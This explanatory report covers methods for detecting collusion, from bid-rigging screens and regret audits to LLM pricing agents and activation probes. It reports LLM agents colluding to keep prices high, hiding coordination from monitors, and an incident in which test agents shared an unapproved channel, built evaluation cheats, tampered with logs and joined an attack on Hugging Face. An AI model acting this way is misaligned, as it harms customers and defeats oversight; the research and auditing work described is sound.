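To build a screen, an economist models how competing firms would behave and looks for patterns in prices or bids that would be rare under that model. If such a pattern turns up, the economist rejects the model, but the firms may still be competing in a way it leaves out. Colluding firms can also pass the screen, since they can produce ordinary-looking prices.

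### Why most flagged markets may be innocent

A screen's false-positive rate is the share of competitive markets that it flags, and its power is the share of collusive markets that it flags. Suppose 1 per cent of markets are collusive, and a screen has a power of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If an authority applies it to 10,000 markets, it can expect these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
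|---|---|---|---|
| **Collusive** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Competitive** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged markets, about 14 per cent, are collusive. The screen helps the authority decide where to look first, since a flagged market is 14 times as likely to be collusive as one picked at random. But an authority that fined the firms in every flagged market would be wrong in about six cases out of seven.

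Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 per cent would raise the collusive share of flagged markets to 45 per cent. Applying a second, equally good screen to the flagged markets instead would raise it to 72 per cent, provided that the two screens make unrelated errors. Two tests on the same prices are unlikely to meet that condition, because an unusual feature of an honest market that triggers one test may also trigger the other.

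The result also depends on how common collusion is, which nobody knows. In *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto estimate that at least about 3 per cent of public procurement auctions in Indonesia are noncompetitive, and at least about 5 per cent of those held electronically. If 5 per cent of markets were collusive, 46 per cent of the markets the original screen flagged would be collusive.

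All these figures assume that competitive markets fit the model the screen is based on. If many don't, the real false-positive rate could be far above 5 per cent.

### Bids that move together

Many screens are designed for procurement auctions, in which a buyer such as a city invites firms to bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins. A cartel typically chooses the winner beforehand and has its other members bid higher, which makes their bids correlated. The economists Bajari and Ye designed a test for this excess correlation in 2003.

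According to *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022), the test assumes independent private values. This means that each firm knows its own costs and can't infer anything about other firms' costs from them. If firms bid honestly, one firm's bid should then not help to predict another's once the economist has controlled for public facts such as the size of the job.

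Firms often share costs that the economist cannot see. Suppose two honest road builders both pay more when asphalt is scarce, and this accounts for a fifth of the variation in each one's bids that public data don't explain. The unexplained parts of their bids will then have a correlation of 0.2. If the bids were independent, 400 auctions would usually produce a correlation within about 0.1 of zero, so a test for independence would almost certainly reject it, and more data would make this false alarm even more likely.

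Competing firms also make mistakes, which a model of perfectly calculated bids does not allow for. Hespanhol and Aswani (2020) argued in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* that tests based on exact equilibrium give too many false positives. Their test assumes that competing firms usually make small errors and occasionally make large ones. But the regulator has to assume what form these errors take, so the test may reject competition only because that assumption is wrong.

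### Bids that a competing firm could easily improve

Chassang and colleagues wanted a screen that would work whatever the firms knew about one another. They studied about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese cities and 78,000 held by a national ministry. They calculated how far each bid was above or below the lowest rival bid. Surprisingly few bids lost by a very small margin.

A clear gap between the winning bid and the next-lowest bid is suspicious because the winner could have asked for more. A firm's profit on a contract is its bid minus its cost. Since the cost cannot be negative, raising the bid by 1 per cent raises the profit by at least 1 per cent. If a firm would lose fewer than about 1 per cent of its contracts by raising its bids this much, it should raise them, whatever its costs are. In parts of the Japanese data, winning bids were so isolated that raising them slightly would have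 lost hardly any contracts.

Somewhat larger price cuts also looked profitable. Chassang and colleagues calculate that a firm that lowered its bids by 2 per cent while its rivals' bids stayed the same would have won 349 per cent more city contracts or 307 per cent more national ones. Suppose a firm bids 100 for city contracts that cost it 90 each. After the cut, it makes 8 instead of 10 on each contract but wins about four and a half times as many, so its total profit more than triples. The cut raises profit unless the firm's original margin was below about 2.6 per cent.

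The screen allows firms' costs to be related, to change over time and to depend on things the economist doesn't observe. But it assumes that winning one auction does not affect a firm's costs in the next. A builder with a full order book might bid high because it has no spare workers, and one entering a new line of work might bid low to gain experience. Chassang and colleagues accept that failing the test does not necessarily mean collusion, and that making so few assumptions reduces the test's power somewhat.

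Evidence from known cartels suggests that a gap around the winning bid can be a sign of collusion. The Japanese Fair Trade Commission investigated four groups of bidders in the national data. In three of them, the gap disappeared once the investigation began. The fourth group, suppliers of prestressed concrete, initially denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding for some time.

Other screens use near-ties to rule out innocent explanations. If the same dairy keeps winning a school's milk contract, it may belong to a cartel, or it may just be closer to the school. But when the two lowest bids are almost equal, competing firms should be about equally likely to win, even if one is the current supplier. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, describe such a test on Ohio school milk auctions. Around Cincinnati, where dairies had colluded in the 1980s, roughly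 80 per cent of narrow winners were the current supplier, compared with about 20 per cent of narrow losers. Elsewhere, the shares were roughly 50 and 43 per cent.

A similar test uses auctions in which every bid exceeded the buyer's secret maximum, so the firms had to bid again. In Japan, the lowest bidder in the first round was also the lowest in the second more than 95 per cent of the time, even when the first bids were almost tied. The second- and third-lowest bidders changed places about half the time. It seems that the firms had chosen a winner and did not much care how the others ranked.

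Once firms know about a screen, they may learn to pass it. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed bidders after an intervention that affected some of them. Those firms began to pass the researchers' test for bid-rigging, but other evidence suggested that they were still colluding and had started to hide it.

### Calibrated regret

The auction screens compare a firm's bids with those of its rivals. Hartline and colleagues' audit examines one seller at a time. It uses the seller's calibrated regret, which is what the seller could have gained by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one.

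Suppose a shop buys an item for 10 and can sell it at 12, 14 or 15. It knows which days will be busy and charges 15 on those days and 12 on quiet ones. The table shows the daily profit the shop would have earned at each price, given what its rival charged.

| | Price posted | Profit at 12 | Profit at 14 | Profit at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five busy days** | 15 | 30 | 56 | 50 |
| **Five quiet days** | 12 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

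The shop earned 5 × 50 + 5 × 20 = 350. If it had charged 14 whenever it charged 15, it would have earned 6 more on each busy day. It could not have improved on 12 on the quiet days. Its calibrated regret is therefore 30 over ten days, or 3 a day. In general, over T periods, it is

max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where pₜ is the price in period t, uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that period, and σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each price.

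A simpler measure would compare the shop's profit with what it could have earned by charging the same price every day. By that measure, the shop would not appear to be overcharging, because the best single price, 14, would have earned only 300. The shop gains more from knowing which days are busy than it loses by overcharging on them. Hartline and colleagues use calibrated regret partly to prevent sellers from using the gains from such information to hide high prices.

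*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the simpler measure can fail even when sellers have no such information. In its example, one seller steers a rival's learning algorithm so that both charge high prices a substantial share of the time. Both earn more than they would by competing, yet neither could have earned noticeably more by sticking to a single price.

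### Why low regret counts as non-collusion

Hartline and colleagues define collusion as a seller keeping its price higher than is in its own interest, given what the others charge. A seller with almost no calibrated regret is already charging close to its most profitable price. If every seller has almost no calibrated regret, their prices will approach an equilibrium in which none could gain by replacing any of its prices.

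The auditor calculates regret with the rival's prices held fixed, ignoring any retaliation that a price cut would have provoked. The audit can therefore catch reward-punishment schemes. For example, the two shops that played grim trigger and posted 15 every day each have a regret of 5 a day, since either could have earned 30 instead of 25 by posting 13.

The audit requires sellers to ignore their rivals' reactions, and Breyer thought a court could hardly order that. Hartline and colleagues think the requirement is reasonable for programs because known algorithms can achieve low regret whatever the other sellers do.

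A seller can also fail the audit because its program is bad at finding profitable prices. The audit does not distinguish between what Calvano and colleagues call genuine and spurious collusion, since either can leave a seller with high regret. Hartline and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, because a firm that wants to make money has little reason to use a program that prices poorly.

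### What the seller has to record

For each period, the seller has to record the price it posted, how much it sold, and the probability that its program would choose each possible price. The auditor needs these probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller did not post.

Suppose that on each busy day the shop's program has a 10 per cent chance of posting a price of 14, and that the shop sells 14 items when it does. The auditor records 14/0.1 = 140 sales for each of those days and zero for each busy day with another price. Over many busy days, the average is about 14, which is what the shop would have sold per day at that price.

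This works only for prices the program sometimes posts, so the original audit required every program to post every price occasionally. The 2025 version drops this requirement. If a program has no chance of posting a price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the nearest lower price the program might have posted. This is the most the seller could have sold, because raising a price does not attract customers.

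The assumption can count against an honest seller. On quiet days, the shop in the example sells 10 items at 12 and never tries a higher price. The auditor would assume that the shop could have sold 10 at 15, for a profit of 50 instead of 20, when it would have sold none. Hartline and colleagues think sellers are responsible for providing enough evidence to show that they are competing.

The evidence may take a long time to collect. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices, posts each at least 5 per cent of the time, and may have a regret of up to 5 per cent of the highest price. The formula in both papers then gives about 293 million periods for 95 per cent confidence. A shop that changed its price once a minute would need more than 550 years to collect that much data. The formula gives an amount that is certain to be enough, and less may do. Still, Hartline and colleagues say that the method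 suits online markets with very frequent sales.

Even perfect records show only what a program did in one run. Suppose a program secretly tossed a coin before it started to decide whether to collude or compete. If the coin told it to compete, it would pass the test. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test on the recorded data can reliably estimate such a program's average regret over both outcomes, so they define non-collusion by the result of a particular run.

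### When the regulator does not know the costs

The auditor in the example knew that the item cost the shop 10. Suppose instead that the auditor was unsure, and the item might have cost 11.50. At that cost, the shop would have made 3.50 on each of the 10 items it sold at 15 on a busy day, or 35 in total. Charging 14 would have earned 2.50 on each of 14 items, which is also 35. On quiet days, 12 would still have been the best price. The shop would therefore have no regret if the item cost 11.50.

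The audit errs in sellers' favor by using whichever plausible cost makes their regret lowest. Hartline and colleagues tested the effect of this in the market described earlier, where sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed. Q-learning programs that did not remember past prices usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65.

At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was about 0.003. If the regulator tolerated a regret of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator considered a cost of 0.3 plausible. The seller had given its program the correct cost, so an investigator would find no false entry.

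A regulator who knows little about costs can miss supracompetitive prices even with a million periods of data. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market. They also suggest that firms supplying pricing software could be required to record the costs their customers enter.

### Collusion that one bidder's record cannot show

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) describes a form of collusion that no test on a single bidder can detect. A bidder's marginal distribution is how often it makes each bid, regardless of what others bid. Two bidders can keep exactly the marginal distributions they would have under competition and still harm the seller by bidding high at the same time and low at the same time.

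Suppose two bidders compete for an item, the highest bid wins, and each bidder's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller's average revenue depends on how the bids are related:

| How the bids are related | Average highest bid |
|---|---|
| **Always equal** | 1/2 |
| **Independent** | 2/3 |
| **Opposite (one bids b, the other 1 − b)** | 3/4 |

If two bidders each make bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher bid, the seller's revenue depends on how the bids are related. If the bids are always equal, the higher bid averages 1/2. If they are independent, the higher bid is below x only when both are, which has probability x², so it averages 2/3. If they are opposite, so that one is high when the other is low by the same amount, the higher bid is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1 and averages 3/4. Moving from independent to equal bids reduces the seller's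 average revenue by a quarter, but each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in all three cases.

A test that uses only one bidder's data and has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent will therefore flag 5 per cent of these colluders, the same share as of honest bidders, and more data on that bidder will not help. Among the 10,000 markets in the earlier example, it would flag 5 of the 100 collusive ones and 495 of the competitive ones. Only 1 per cent of the flagged markets would be collusive, the same share as among all 10,000.

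The result holds only if the common influence on the bids changes independently from one auction to the next. Otherwise, each bidder's own bids will show a pattern over time that a test could detect. The seller's loss also does not always go to the colluders. If an outsider always bids 0.9, for example, two colluders who value the item at 1 can lose by bidding alike, because they win less often. But in simulations where the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably, the colluders gained in every case that Xu and colleagues tried.

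Audits based on calibrated regret may also miss this conduct. In Xu and colleagues' model, even honest bidders make random errors, which cost them money and give them some regret. Colluders who make the same errors together have less regret. In one set of simulations, honest bidders had a regret of about 0.0084, and colluders whose bids were almost perfectly coordinated had about 0.0068 less. A regret threshold high enough for the honest bidders to pass would therefore let the colluders pass too.

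Xu and colleagues found this in every simulation they ran but have not proved that it always holds. The result also depends on the assumption that the unexplained part of honest bids is error. If that part instead reflects useful information the auditor doesn't have, honest bidders would have little regret, and a stricter threshold might catch the colluders.

### Two copies of one language model

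Two bidders might behave alike without any agreement if they use the same language model and it reacts similarly to the same public information. To test this, Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid in a simulated auction. They deployed each model three times with different instructions, as if three firms were using it, and ran 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They then removed the part of each bid that public information about the orders could explain, and measured the correlation between the remainders.

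At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation was 0.053 between two deployments of the same model and 0.0001 between different models. The first figure is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.030 to 0.078.

The effect is small, though. With an average correlation of 0.053, one deployment's unexplained bids account for less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the other's. An investigator who suspected one particular pair would need about 2,800 auctions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation. Correlations also varied widely between individual developers, from −0.05 to 0.17.

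The result is less clear at other temperatures. When the researchers controlled most fully for public information, the confidence interval excluded zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. Correlations tended to fall as the temperature rose, so Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require higher temperatures. But the models' bids also became more erratic, which a firm might not accept. Many of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and current models might behave differently.

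### Why comparing bidders may not be enough

A test that compares two bidders does not have the same blind spot. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the test could detect weaker correlations as the number of auctions, N, increased. It had a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of about 3.1/√N, which is 0.22 for 200 auctions and 0.022 for 20,000.

These simulations assumed that honest bidders were independent, the same assumption that caused problems for tests of excess correlation. To see how realistic it was, Xu and colleagues studied auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, where companies called builders bid to have their block of transactions added next. Their data covered 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days.

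Many pairs of builders bid very similarly, often because one company was lawfully operating under several names. After Xu and colleagues removed the pairs known to belong to the same operator, flagging only 5 per cent of the rest required a correlation threshold of 0.81. When they also removed pairs that submitted bids at about the same time, the threshold fell to 0.50.

More data did not solve the problem. Among 55 pairs with long shared records, increasing the sample from 100 to 3,000 auctions reduced the correlation that chance alone might produce from 0.15 to 0.03. But the threshold needed to pass 95 per cent of the actual pairs fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. A longer record allows a more precise estimate of the correlation between two honest bidders, but does not remove that correlation.

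The remaining pairs are those that Xu and colleagues could not link to the same operator, and nobody has checked that they are honest. If some of them collude, the true threshold for honest bidders could be lower than 0.50. Xu and colleagues also assume that builders who bid at the same moment share equipment. If some of those builders were real competitors, removing their pairs made the threshold too low.

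The two parts of the study describe different markets, since Ethereum builders do not use language models to bid. A correlation of 0.053 would be far below either threshold, but would probably also do little harm. Xu and colleagues estimate that two Ethereum builders with a correlation of 0.50 would cost sellers 0.46 per cent of their revenue, and five would cost 4.6 per cent.

### Counting decision-makers

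Since lawful common ownership and secret coordination can look the same in these data, Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the participants' squared shares. The index is 0.1 for ten equal participants and 1 for a single one. They define a builder's share as how often it held the leading bid.

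| How Xu and colleagues grouped the bidders | Number | Index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every name separately** | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| **Names with a known common operator together** | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| **Names that also bid alike together** | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

A market that seemed to have 40 competitors was therefore about as concentrated as one with four competitors of equal size. A regulator can find this out without deciding whether anyone colluded, and it may be reason enough to watch a market more closely.

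Bid similarity was a good but imperfect guide to common ownership. With a similarity threshold of 0.80, the method found about 96 per cent of the pairs known to share an operator and wrongly linked about 5 per cent of the other pairs. With a threshold of 0.90, it split up one operator's five names and merged two operators that the records listed separately. The results come from a single day. The ownership records covered only half of the 48 builders, because the researchers could trace a builder only if it had won an auction.

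Counting separate decision-makers would also do little about the shared language models that prompted the proposal. If the correlation between two firms' bids were 0.053, it would be far below any threshold that Xu and colleagues used for grouping bidders, so a regulator would count the firms as separate. The regulator would have to ask the firms to learn that both relied on the same model.

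## Can the intent of language-model agents be read from what they write?

A seller that uses a language model to set prices leaves more evidence than a list of prices. Someone wrote instructions for the model, and the model usually writes out some reasoning before it chooses a price. It may also keep notes for its next decision or send messages to other agents. An investigator can search this text for the reasons behind the pricing, which are missing from a price series.

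Some of what language-model agents write is more direct evidence of intent than the rest. If one agent offers another a deal to raise prices, the offer is itself part of the conduct. A reason an agent writes only for itself is weaker evidence, because something else may have led to the price. Agents may also arrive at high prices without writing anything about them.

### Pricing agents that keep notes

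In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market with language models. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent received its costs, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new plans and chose a price. The agents could not send each other messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program.

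The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. They compared two versions of the instructions. In P1, they repeated that profit was the goal and told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In P2, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices and pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales.

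If each item costs 1 to supply, competing sellers in this market would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The researchers ran each version 21 times, and both versions produced prices above the competitive level. With P2, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69. P1 led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and profits close to the monopoly level.

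P2 encourages the agent to be ruthless towards its competitor, which helps customers. But because P2 sounds more ruthless and P1 reads like ordinary business advice, someone who read only the instructions would probably have mistakenly worried about P2 instead of P1. The P1 agents already had the information that P2 supplied. When the researchers asked them whether undercutting increases sales, they consistently answered that it does.

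The wording of the instructions mattered in auctions too. Two agents bid for an item that was worth the same to both. Competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value and left them no profit, while if both had bid almost nothing, each would have earned an average of 50 per cent of the item's value. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each earned 11.5 per cent on average, and those told that higher bids win more often each earned 0.6 per cent.

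In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the P1 instructions. The average price was 1.79, which is 71 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit was only 43 per cent of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. The newer model still priced above the competitive level, but it earned less by doing so than GPT-4 had with the same instructions.

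Most of these experiments paired identical agents, but real competitors may use different ones. When Fish and colleagues matched a P1 agent with a P2 agent, both still charged supracompetitive prices, but the P1 agent charged less than it did against another P1 agent. The P2 agent charged less than the P1 agent and earned more. Xu and colleagues report that, in a study by Keppo and co-authors (2026), language-model agents raised prices by about 22 per cent, but by only 7 to 10 per cent when the agents differed from one another.

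### What the agents wrote about price wars

Fish and colleagues divided the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and searched them for the phrases "price war" and "pricing war". Of the 239 sentences they found, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 per cent of those came from P1 agents, whose prices were higher. If we take the sentences at face value, the agents kept their prices up partly because they expected a competitor to retaliate. Harrington's definition of collusion requires strategies that punish a price cut, so this would be important evidence.

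The agents' prices give some support to this reading. If the competitor's price was 0.10 lower in one period, the agent's price in the next was about 0.01 lower with P1 and about 0.002 lower with P2. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that is steeper under P1. But the punishment is very mild compared with the sharp price cuts of the Q-learning programs. The estimates average over ordinary price changes, so the agents may have reacted more strongly to large cuts.

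Fish and colleagues tested whether the written plans affected prices with a method they call implantation. They returned a simulation to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", and deleted its other notes. They then let the agent choose a price and compared it with the price from the original run. Over 3,024 trials, sentences like this one raised prices by 0.039 on average. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

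The researchers deleted the other notes in both tests, so the deletion alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The agents evidently acted on what the sentences meant, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The test also shows how an agent responds to a plan that somebody else put in its notes, which works much like an instruction, but not whether the reasons the agent wrote in the original run led to its original prices.

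The 239 sentences about price wars make up less than 0.3 per cent of the total, so the agents set most of their prices without mentioning them. Fish and colleagues argue that P1 agents were inclined to avoid price wars even when they did not write about them, because the implanted warnings raised prices by 0.058 for P2 agents but only 0.020 for P1 agents. Another possible explanation is that the P1 agents' prices were already higher and had less room to rise. If Fish and colleagues are right, an investigator who relied on the notes would have missed much of the tendency that kept prices high.

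### Can an agent's reasons be taken at face value?

The best argument for taking written reasoning seriously is that it often matches behaviour. Fish and colleagues sorted all the plans by subject and found that P2 agents wrote more about undercutting and exploring, while P1 agents wrote more about keeping prices steady and reacting to the competitor. The two groups' prices differed in the same way. The implantation tests add evidence that the written reasoning can also affect the decision.

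Another of their experiments shows that what agents write can fail to match how they price. The researchers changed P2 to tell the agents that profit is better received sooner than later. In theory, caring less about the future should weaken collusion. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, but a set of plans was 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. An investigator who counted such remarks would have concluded that these agents worried about retaliation at least as much as the P1 agents did, although P1 led to higher prices.

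Asking a model directly may not help. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion or a cartel, it replied that it would not. A cautious merchant might trust that answer, use the model to set prices, and end up charging supracompetitive ones. The answer could even be true, since two agents that never communicate have not formed a cartel in the usual sense. Fish and colleagues also cite Manning, Zhu and Horton, who found that language models do not reliably describe how they would act in different situations.

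The usefulness of written reasoning may also change from one model to the next. In September 2024, when discussing its o1-preview model, OpenAI wrote that a chain of thought "enables us to observe the model thinking in a legible way". In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Offers, refusals and silence

An agent's offer to another agent is easier to interpret than the reasons it writes privately. If one agent proposes a price and another accepts, the investigator does not need to know whether either was sincere, because each can act on what the other wrote. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated businesses, in which language models colluded by communicating through means other than prices. Such messages would show how the agents coordinated, but not that the firms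 using the agents wanted them to, so the investigator would still need the firms' instructions and e-mails.

According to Rose and colleagues, Syrnikov and co-authors found in 2026 that telling agents not to collude does not by itself prevent collusion when the agents are under pressure to get good results. A ban in the instructions is therefore evidence of what a firm wanted, but only weak evidence of what its agents did.

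In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight members, all running the language model Qwen3-14B. The members discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. Some members received private instructions to push the other option without being noticed. In 900 of the discussions, the instructions also let each of these members choose whether to join the scheme or refuse.

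The researchers counted an agent as joining if it agreed in private or voted for the unsupported option. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused, but only 674 of those who joined did both. Some of the others had no partner to write to, but many appear to have agreed and then voted honestly, or voted for the unsupported option without having agreed. Private agreement therefore predicted an agent's vote only imperfectly.

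Other agents coordinate without putting it into words. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the markets among themselves without exchanging messages. Rose and colleagues examined other researchers' experiments in which agents colluded without being told to. In one, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

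Even colluders who write to each other in private may leave little evidence in the public record. In 57 per cent of the attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. To test how much the public discussion could reveal, they labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on the labels. When they allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of the discussions without collusion, the classifier caught 5 per cent of the attempts. But most attempts without public argument failed. At least one colluder had argued openly in 81 per cent of the successful attempts, presumably because it is hard to win over a committee without speaking.

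### What the Hugging Face logs showed

Investigators had an unusually full record of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in its own isolated environment, were taking a security test called ExploitGym. They found a way to share an unapproved message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members from the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

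The logs left little doubt that the agents had coordinated. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents discussed their plans directly on the message board, whereas in the pricing experiments an investigator has to infer from prices whether one agent is responding to another.

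One agent refused to take part after concluding that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and it wrote that this was malicious. Its refusal is also evidence about the agents that took part, because it shows that an agent could recognise from the available information that something was wrong.

The agents' motive was harder to establish. OpenAI's first account, as summarised by the news site The Decoder, was that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring program worked. Both accounts describe attempts to cheat, but with different aims. METR worded its conclusion cautiously even though its investigators could study the agents' reasoning as well as their messages.

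The investigation also had practical limits. To read all 70,000 messages in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 3,900 a day. They worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact the report, though METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The attempts to tamper with logs are a further problem, because future investigators may depend on records that the agents can alter.

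Even a reader who correctly identified what the agents wanted could not tell from the messages alone why the agents wanted it. Before the report appeared, METR had called on AI companies to investigate how training and working conditions give rise to such motives.

### Looking for collusion inside the models

Some researchers look for collusion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones by their activations. This might reveal coordination that the agents never put into words, but it requires access to the activations of every agent's model.

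Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random colluding case higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games in which one player secretly signalled the card count to another through casual remarks. The best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples of the committee discussions.

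Mohsin and Rahman argue that such results look better than they are. In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction plus a note saying the agent had decided to refuse. Rose and colleagues' published probe did not distinguish these agents from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman's rebuilt version of another detector, AcMAS, flagged 88 per cent of the colluders, 85 per cent of the refusers and 19 per cent of agents with no special instruction.

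Scoring a discussion after the vote can also inflate the results, because researchers can then identify successful collusion by looking at who voted for the wrong option. That rule alone had an AUROC of 0.990, but it can't help anyone prevent the outcome because it requires the votes to have been cast.

Mohsin and Rahman trained one probe to separate instructed colluders from honest agents and refusers. They trained another to separate agents that freely joined a scheme from agents that refused. Both of these groups had the same instructions. The table compares the two probes' results in the committee experiment.

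| Test | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| **AUROC, colluders against refusers** | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| **The same, with the private instructions and messages removed** | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| **Attempts caught before the vote, with 1 per cent false alarms** | 86% | 45% |

The first probe catches more attempts, but it relies mostly on the instruction to collude. It flagged 59 per cent of the discussions in which the colluders had neither made a private deal nor voted for the scheme. An instruction to collude is good evidence of what its author wanted, but an investigator who has the instructions can read them. The second probe comes closer to detecting the agent's own decision, but it misses more than half of the attempts. If 1 per cent of committees were colluding, only about 31 per cent of those it flagged would be real cases.

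A probe is more useful when there is no instruction to read. Mohsin and Rahman retrained some agents on colluders' replies, so that they pushed the unsupported option without being prompted to. The first probe separated these agents from similarly trained honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold set in the earlier experiment, it raised false alarms in 21 per cent of the discussions with the honest agents. The second probe raised no false alarms in those discussions, but it detected only 14 per cent of the colluding groups.

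Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, tried to learn what a model's activations represent by translating them into words the model is disposed to produce. Just before a reply, words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in 86 of 100 colluding agents, and in 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. Counting only words for remorse, the figures were 51 and 3.

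The two groups had different instructions, so the words of remorse may reflect those instructions rather than guilt, as in Mohsin and Rahman's experiment. A test that treated any of these words as a sign of collusion would also flag a third of the honest agents.

Molinari and Bettineschi have stronger evidence about how a hidden signal works. In the blackjack game, they swapped the receiving player's internal representations of "hot" and "negative", two possible card counts. That player then read 57 per cent of negative counts as hot, compared with 2 per cent without the swap. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. Like implantation, this shows that the content affected the decision, but the swap changed the activations instead of the agent's notes.

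They also developed a detector that needs no examples of known colluders. It looks for words that two agents' activations share with each other more than with the rest of the group. Averaged over four models, its AUROC was 0.921 for committees and 0.991 for blackjack. In a third set of tasks, where agents had different jobs, such as one developer and three reviewers, it fell to 0.519, close to chance. Honest agents with similar jobs also share ideas that the others do not. In groups of four, the method can separate the colluding pair from the honest pair but cannot identify which pair is colluding.

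Nearly all these results come from agents that researchers had told or trained to collude. Rose and colleagues found that their probes transferred only partly to agents that began colluding without instructions. Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probes on another set of such agents and got an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. A classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because those agents discussed their collusion openly. The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments also colluded without being told to, but they had no channel in which to discuss it, so probes and word counts might both miss them.

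## How do courts, regulators and organisers decide in practice?

American courts decided price-fixing cases long before sellers used software, and they could never read sellers' minds. To infer an agreement, they look for evidence besides the prices themselves. Legislators and tournament organisers have more freedom, because they can ban something easier to observe, such as shared pricing software or a large group of entries, whether or not anyone agreed to collude. Any such rule will punish some people who acted independently, miss some who colluded, or both.

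### Evidence besides the prices

Lawyers call the additional evidence "plus factors". As Hartline and colleagues explain, this evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. Common examples are a secret exchange of price plans and a price rise that would lose money unless competitors followed. Suppose both shops in the earlier example post a price of 13, and one raises it to 15. That shop will sell nothing that day unless the other raises its price too. If both do so on the same morning, just after their owners have had dinner together, a court could infer an agreement even if nobody wrote it down.

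Plus factors can greatly reduce false accusations. In the earlier example of a screen, only 80 of the 575 flagged markets were collusive. If investigators find a secret exchange of price plans in 60 of those 80 markets and in 5 of the 495 competitive ones, a court that acts only on these 65 cases will be right in 92 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent if it acted on every flagged market. But it will miss the other 20 collusive markets, probably including any where programs learned to keep prices high without their owners exchanging plans.

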